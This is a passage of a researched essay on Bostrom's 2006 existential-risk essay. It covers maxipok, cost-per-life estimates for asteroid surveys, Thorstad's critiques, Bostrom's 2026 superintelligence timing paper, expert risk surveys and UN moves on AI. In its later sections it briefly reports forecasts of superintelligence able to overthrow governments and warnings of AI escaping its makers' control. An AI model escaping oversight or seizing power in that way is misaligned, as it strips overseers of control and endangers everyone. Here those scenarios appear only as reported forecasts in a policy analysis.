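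Bostrom applied the same reasoning to superintelligence and concluded that it would be good to have it early. He argued that we would have to face its dangers eventually, and that once we had it, it could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous interval between nanotechnological weapons and the defence against them. But he thought nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception he allowed was that nanotechnology might usefully come first if it is important to reach superintelligence by uploading human minds, because it would make uploading much easier.

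The weak point is the premise that the dangers have to be faced anyway. Even if that is true, their size may depend on when we face them. If designers need time to learn how to give such a machine the right goals, an earlier arrival leaves them less time, and the added risk could outweigh the help against nanotechnology. Bostrom doesn't compare the two in the paper.

He also recommended pursuing surveillance technology "as vigorously as possible", along with ways of enhancing intelligence, because both would make it easier to enforce regulations. In a footnote, he conceded that dictators could misuse surveillance and favoured a two-way version in which citizens can watch those watching them. The essay for Davos mentions surveillance only as a tool of the totalitarian world government and omits his earlier view that it could be part of the solution.

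The last omission is the moral rule at the end of the paper, which Bostrom named maxipok: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where an okay outcome is any that avoids existential disaster. He distinguished it from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the least bad worst case. Since we can never exclude extinction, the worst case is the same whatever we do, and maximin would imply that we should enjoy ourselves while we can.

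An outcome can count as "okay" under maxipok even if it includes the ten-year Nazi-style empire that Bostrom had classed as endurable, provided humanity later recovers. Applied strictly, the rule would have us accept such an empire in return for even the smallest reduction in existential risk. Bostrom meant it only as a rule of thumb for keeping priorities straight, since there are other moral aims. In 2006 he asked leaders to take "the most cost-effective steps", a different standard that allows them to consider what else the money could buy.

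### Is a 1% risk worth the money?

By that standard, the essay's claim that even a 1% probability of extinction would deserve serious attention also needs an estimate of how much a policy would reduce the risk. A 1% risk to the 6.5 billion people alive in 2006 amounts to 65 million expected deaths, but the value of a policy depends on how many of those deaths it would prevent. A programme that lowered the risk from 1% to 0.99% would save 650,000 lives in expectation.

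Resources reports that Posner had proposed a simple formula for how much to spend on prevention, the cost of the disaster multiplied by its probability. This cannot be right as a budget. If each life is worth $9 million, a figure that American agencies use, a 1% risk of killing 6.5 billion people would justify spending $585 trillion, more than ten times what the world produced in 2006, whether or not the spending reduced the risk.

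Bostrom's request for a few million dollars is much easier to justify. According to *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (Newberry, 2021), the most effective traditional charities save a life for roughly $3,500. To match them, $5 million of research would have to save about 1,400 lives in expectation, which means lowering the chance of extinction by about one in 4.5 million. If the risk is 1%, the research would have to remove one part in 45,000 of that risk. Nobody can prove that it would, but it isn't an extravagant hope, and the calculation includes only people already alive.

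Most writers on the subject count future people as well. Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, argued that the expected value of preventing extinction could be high even if the probability was very low, because that value includes all future human lives. He illustrated this with a hypothetical plan to find, and if necessary deflect, every dangerous asteroid over the following century. Newberry later redid the calculation for the surveys astronomers had actually carried out. He divided their cost by the product of the probability of an impact, the number of lives it would end, and the chance that early detection would avert the loss.

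For asteroids between one and ten kilometres across, he assumed a survey cost of $600 million, a 1 in 5,000 chance of an impact in a century, 1.9 billion deaths, and a 1 in 20 chance that warning would help. This gives about $31,600 per life saved. For those over ten kilometres, the chance of an impact is only 1 in 1.5 million, and he assumed a 1% chance that it would end humanity. If 10¹⁴ people live in the future, all on Earth, the surveys cost $18,000 per life saved. If humanity spreads through the solar system and 10²⁷ people live in the future, each dollar saves about 500 million lives. The last two results are for the same surveys and differ only because of a guess about how many people will ever live.

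Newberry's figures for further surveys deserve more caution. Astronomers have now found over 95% of the asteroids larger than a kilometre, and the remaining risk of a catastrophic impact this century is about 1 in 120,000. He estimates that another $1.2 billion could save lives at about $75,000 each, but he assumes that the work would remove nearly all the expected deaths and leaves out the 1 in 20 chance he had used before. Including that chance raises the cost to about $1.5 million per life. That would still pass a US government test, but it is hundreds of times what the best charities need to save a life. A survey that finds nothing can sharply lower the subjective probability of disaster, which is what Bostrom means by risk. But a survey saves lives only if it finds an asteroid on course for the Earth and somebody can do something about it.

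The philosopher David Thorstad has challenged the astronomical figures on other grounds. In "High risk, low reward", for which Harris's *Summary* gives a plain account, he argues that people who believe existential risk is very high should put a lower value on reducing it. His simplest model shows why. Suppose each century of civilisation has value v and humanity faces the same risk r of extinction in every century. The expected value of the future is then

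v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, this comes to only four more centuries. If we remove a fraction f of the risk in the present century alone, the expected gain is f × v, whatever r is. Even eliminating this century's risk would gain us only the value of one century, because the same danger returns in the next. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is worth a whole century's value if r is 1%, but only a twentieth of that if r is 20%.

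According to a summary of another Thorstad paper, "Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk", he believes standard calculations inflate the value of risk reduction by many orders of magnitude. One of the mistakes concerns cumulative risk. For humanity to have even a one-in-a-million chance of lasting another billion years, the average risk per century would have to be below about 1.4 in a million, which making a single century safer would not achieve.

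Economists have found that background risk can also have the opposite effect. In an example from the American Economic Association, a society that eliminates the threat of catastrophic climate change becomes somewhat less willing to pay for asteroid defence, because it can now tolerate more risk elsewhere. In Thorstad's model, removing a lasting threat makes asteroid defence more valuable, because the people it saves have a longer future ahead of them. These arguments can both be right, since the first is about how much risk a society will tolerate and the second is about how long it will last. In both, the value of reducing one risk depends on the others.

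*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, disputes the size of the constant risk. It cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks that a commonly used figure of 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high. Humanity can expect to last about 1,000 more years if the risk is 0.1% a year, and about 10,000 if it is 0.01%. Someone who finds the two equally credible should expect 5,500 years, which is equivalent to a constant risk of about 0.018% a year, much closer to Ng's figure than to the usual one. The reply adds that most of the disasters people worry about, including nuclear war, would probably leave survivors, who might go on for a very long time. This second point helps Bostrom less than it seems to, because his definition of existential disaster also includes a collapse without recovery.

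Thorstad sees one good way to combine high risk with astronomical value, the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that the risk is high now but will soon become very low and stay there. Making this century safe would then secure nearly all of the future. The discussion of his post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* considers a model in which safety research causes this drop by reducing the risk exponentially, and quickly enough. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán extends the same family of models to other patterns of risk and growth to find out when reducing existential risk should be a global priority.

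Bostrom had written in 2002 that humankind might be approaching "a critical phase in its career". This sounds like the time of perils, but he did not argue in either text that the danger would pass. Some of his examples suggest it might not. The race between self-replicating probes, for instance, would begin only once humanity, or its machines, had started to colonise space.

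## 2006 to 2026: how the essay was received and how its claims have held up

The essay drew little notice. An early response, the blog post *Doom soon?* (1 March 2006), attributes to Bostrom the view that humankind has "about a 50% chance" of being annihilated this century. The figure comes from Martin Rees, who applied it to the survival of civilisation. The blogger also misread the essay's warning about cultural debasement as a warning about transhumanism, although the same post calls Bostrom a transhumanist.

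In July 2008, at a conference his institute held in Oxford on global catastrophic risks, Bostrom repeated the essay's closing line about gloomy despondency almost word for word, according to Times Higher Education's *University of Oxford* (2008). The essay had applied the line to existential risks, but at the conference he applied it to global catastrophic risks, which people are more willing to hear about. The *Review of Contemporary Philosophy* reprinted the essay in 2009, and his institute's website still listed it in December 2015.

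No known evidence shows that the essay changed any government's policy. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* reached far more people, and Bill Gates recommended it. Lagorce had expected to see Gates at Davos in 2006, but nothing suggests that Gates had come across the essay before he recommended the book.

### The restatement of 2013

Bostrom gave policymakers a much fuller version in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012), which the journal *Global Policy* printed in 2013. The paper replaced the bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers with four new classes, which depend on the idea of "technological maturity", meaning a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible.

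| Class in 2013 | What happens | Example from the 2006 essay |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | Designer pathogens |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | A totalitarian world government that bans enhancement |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity but irreversibly wastes most of its potential | Robotic probes that use up the cosmos |
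| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, which later events destroy | None |

"Technological maturity" is a more neutral term than "posthumanity", but with either term, staying permanently at today's level of technology would count as an existential catastrophe.

With the fourth class, Bostrom gives reasons why the danger might pass, which he never argued in the earlier texts. A mature civilisation would have colonies that no disaster on one planet could destroy, few dangerous technologies left to discover, and superintelligent advice. If he is right, getting through the next few centuries would secure most of the future, as the "time of perils" hypothesis requires. The colonies are probably the weakest of the three reasons, since they protect against an asteroid but not against a hostile superintelligence that can reach them.

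Bostrom also wrote that estimates of 10–20% for total existential risk this century were "fairly typical among those who have examined the issue". His footnote cites two figures, near the two ends of that range. One is a median of 19% from an informal poll at the 2008 conference. The other comes from the British government's Stern Review of climate economics, which assumed a 0.1% annual chance of extinction, or 9.5% over a century. Stern's team needed a number for discounting future benefits and had not examined the dangers one by one. Both figures are for extinction alone, so they don't directly support an estimate of total existential risk, which also includes some disasters that leave survivors.

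In 2013 Bostrom warned against two things he had once recommended. The Davos essay had presented work on lesser catastrophes as a welcome side benefit, but he now feared that new money would go mainly to global catastrophes with little existential risk, or to minor risks that established disciplines already knew how to study. The 2002 paper had defended preemptive force. In 2013 he wrote that governments could use speculative dangers to justify aggression and oppressive security bureaucracies, and that this could easily increase existential risk.

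### The hazards twenty years on

The essay's claims about asteroids have held up most clearly. Astronomers have found nearly all of the large asteroids, and in September 2022 NASA tested deflection by crashing its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, which is about 160 metres across. The impact shortened Dimorphos's orbit around a larger asteroid by roughly half an hour, without the nuclear charge that Bostrom had suggested.

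A smaller asteroid, 2024 YR4, illustrated his point about subjective probability. In February 2025 astronomers put its chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 at about 3%. Within days, further observations brought the figure close to zero, although the asteroid's path had not changed.

Physicists opened the Large Hadron Collider in 2008 and have run it at record energies without causing a catastrophe. Tegmark and Bostrom had calculated that the danger from accelerators was below one in a trillion a year, but Bostrom argued in a 2013 paper that figures this small are hard to trust because the calculation itself may be wrong. Suppose that one such analysis in 10,000 contains a fatal error, and that when it does, the true risk is one in a million. The overall risk is then about one in ten billion, a hundred times the published figure. That is still very small, but almost all of it comes from the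 chance that the analysis is wrong.

Nuclear arsenals have shrunk since 2006, from roughly 27,000 warheads to about 12,200 at the start of 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The larger arsenals that worried Bostrom have not appeared, but China is expanding its forces quickly, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026.

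Bostrom's judgement that existing nuclear stockpiles would "probably" not cause extinction depends largely on how severe a nuclear winter would be. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. In 2022 a group of climate and crop modellers estimated in *Nature Food* that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people. Researchers at Los Alamos had argued in 2018 that most of the soot from a smaller war, between India and Pakistan, would never rise high enough to have such an effect. The two sides disagree mainly about how much would burn and how high the smoke would go, which nobody can test at full scale. More than a billion people would survive even if five billion died, so Bostrom's judgement about extinction still looks reasonable. The soot models don't show whether the survivors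 could rebuild.

The essay's first hazard, engineered pathogens, has become more worrying. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which would be dangerous without any of the fine-tuning Bostrom had imagined. All known life builds its proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA from "right-handed" sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed. Immune systems and natural predators recognise microbes by the shapes of their molecules, so they might largely fail to notice a mirror bacterium, and it could spread through people, animals, plants and soil. The scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror cells, thought that building one was at least a decade away and asked that nobody try.

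This resembles the self-copying robot that Bostrom feared most in 2002, except that biologists can already see most of the steps towards it. Nobody has built the robot or the general-purpose assembler that would make it, and molecular nanotechnology now ranks lower among existential risks. Participants in the Oxford poll gave nanotechnological weapons a 5% chance of causing extinction by 2100, the same as superintelligence. Twelve years later, the philosopher Toby Ord, a colleague of Bostrom's, did not list nanotechnology separately in the table of risks in his book *The Precipice*. The technology may still be possible, but if it comes, it will probably come after superintelligence, the order Bostrom preferred in 2002.

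Researchers now disagree about whether self-improving computers more intelligent than humans are one year away or fifteen. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a conversation in November between two of them, Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo. Erdil, the more sceptical of the two, gave a chance of around 20% that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%.

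Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined its board, goes further. Speaking as a private citizen, he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that without a slowdown there was a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. He thought that no current method had better than even odds of keeping such a system under control. These are forecasts, and Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Still, the hazard from AI has developed faster than any other on the essay's list.

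### Bostrom on whether to hurry

Al-Sibai (2025), in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, reported an interview in which Bostrom said that it was "all happening now" and that the speed impressed him. A few months later, Bostrom returned to the question of whether it would be good to have superintelligence early. In 2002 he had briefly answered that it would, because superintelligence would reduce other risks.

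Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who are already alive. Without superintelligence, he assumes, they have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine might hold everybody's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone at once, a launch raises life expectancy whenever

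(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Waiting may be better than either, because safety research can lower the risk in the meantime, though people go on dying while it does. Suppose the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r, while the annual death rate is m₀ before a successful launch and m₁ after it. The best time to wait is then

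t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the risk starts at 50% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives a wait of about nine years. By then the risk has fallen to about 19%. If it starts at 20%, the wait is only eight months, and the risk at launch is again about 19%. The starting risk affects how long it takes to reach the acceptable level, but not the level itself.

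Most people would find a 19% chance of killing everyone appallingly high. That figure follows from the assumption that death from old age and death in a universal catastrophe are equally bad for the person who dies, and that nothing else is lost. Someone who follows maxipok, Bostrom's own rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential disaster, would instead wait until the risk from AI had fallen below 1%. Starting from 50%, with the same rate of research, that would take about 38 years. This calculation uses the Stern Review's 0.1% a year as the risk of extinction from other causes and assumes that a successful launch removes it.

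Bostrom acknowledges the gap in a foreword to the version he posted online, where he says he had planned to analyse timing from the standpoint of existential risk as well, but set it aside for future work "which might never get done". So the paper doesn't contradict his 2003 argument that safety should take priority over speed, because that argument counted future generations.

His later models add discounting, aversion to risk and tests of the system's safety. In these models, the best course is often to pause for months or a few years once the system exists, when researchers can examine it and make progress quickly. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He also lists ways a pause could go wrong, including a drift towards the totalitarian control he had warned Davos about.

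Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarised the paper as a case for going ahead despite some risk to the species. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, read it as an argument for rushing, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. His reading has some support, since in many of the paper's models the best launch date is earlier than would happen by default. But the models also correct the weakness in the 2002 argument, which ignored the possibility that a later superintelligence might be safer. Bostrom has yet to run the comparison for future generations, who were the main reason he gave for caring about existential risk.

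### Later estimates

The 2008 poll was the first attempt to survey a group. Its participants were mostly academic experts on various catastrophes who had come to a conference on the subject, and Bostrom warned that they might not represent experts in general. An article on the IEET site reported that fear of people misusing new technologies dominated their answers.

In 2020 Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, including one in ten from AI. These figures were his considered judgement, not the output of a model. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute took a more systematic approach, paying 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about short-term events, to forecast, argue and revise. The two groups hardly converged over months of argument, and the median expert ended with a 6% chance of extinction by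 2100, compared with 1% for the median superforecaster.

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, to an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July. This makes the superforecasters' 1% estimate less reassuring, since some of them had doubted the danger partly because they expected slower progress. It doesn't show that either group's estimate of extinction was too low, because an AI can be capable without being deadly.

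In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Some individuals have recently given higher figures. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI Security Institute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano as giving the same odds of disaster if developers proceed as fast as they can.

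| Who and when | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford poll, 2008 | 19% (median) | Human extinction by 2100 |
| Ord, 2020 | 1 in 6 | Existential catastrophe within a century |
| Experts in the tournament, 2022 | 6% (median) | Human extinction by 2100 |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | 1% (median) | Human extinction by 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% (median) | Extinction or permanent loss of power because of AI |
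| Irving, October 2026 | About 50% | Everyone dying because of AI |
| Christiano, November 2026 | 50% | Disaster if AI development goes at full speed |

The table's rows measure different things, a defect it shares with Bostrom's 2006 list. The table also can't show a trend, because the last two rows are the opinions of two people who have spent years on the problem, while the rows above them are mostly group medians. All five earlier estimates are below the 25% that Bostrom called the lowest defensible figure, though his figure had no deadline. None of the five is below the 1% that he thought would still justify taking the subject seriously.

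### Has the neglect ended?

Bostrom's complaint that humanity had not spent "even a few million dollars" on thinking about its survival is out of date. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI safe, and in 2023 the British government committed £100 million to the task force that became its AI Security Institute. The British money also pays for work on cyberattacks and other lesser harms, but it is far more than the three salaried researchers who worked with Bostrom in the early days of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute could have expected. Oxford closed that institute in 2024, in what Bostrom called "death by bureaucracy".

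It has also become respectable for powerful people to mention extinction. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The position of the World Economic Forum, Bostrom's original host, has changed less. For its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), more than 1,300 leaders and experts ranked global risks. "Adverse outcomes of AI" came 30th over two years and fifth over ten, the largest rise between the two horizons. The Forum attributes the rise to anxiety about "labour markets, societies and security", and its announcement does not mention extinction. When respondents chose the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, 4% chose AI, placing it eighth. Other "frontier technologies" ranked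 33rd over two years and 25th over ten.

These rankings don't separate concern about existential risk from other concerns about AI, since a respondent who fears mass unemployment would tick the same box as one who fears human extinction. The survey's longest horizon is still ten years, as it was in 2006, but many researchers now expect superintelligence within that time.

The United Nations has moved closer to Bostrom's subject. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting of governments (United Nations, *Secretary-General Welcomes UNGA Decision to Establish New Mechanisms Promoting International Cooperation*, 2025). According to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026), the panel warned in June 2026 that malicious people could use AI to do "catastrophic harm", and that AI could also do such harm "on its own". "On its own" covers a machine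 that escapes its makers' control, although "catastrophic" can mean much less than the end of humanity.

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree on a worldwide framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He was speaking in Barbados at the end of an AI safety summit, where participants also urged support for an effort to keep the most advanced models under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with common safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements.

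The next day Guterres took the matter to the Security Council. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that the dangers he described included automated targeting, AI in the command of nuclear weapons and the spread of falsehoods. Most of these are threats to peace that happen to involve AI, and a government could act on all of them without believing that AI might one day cause human extinction. The framework he wants would still be the closest yet to the international arrangement that Bostrom proposed in 2002. Guterres gave member states a year to develop it, and Christiano sees a one in three chance of superintelligence in the same period.
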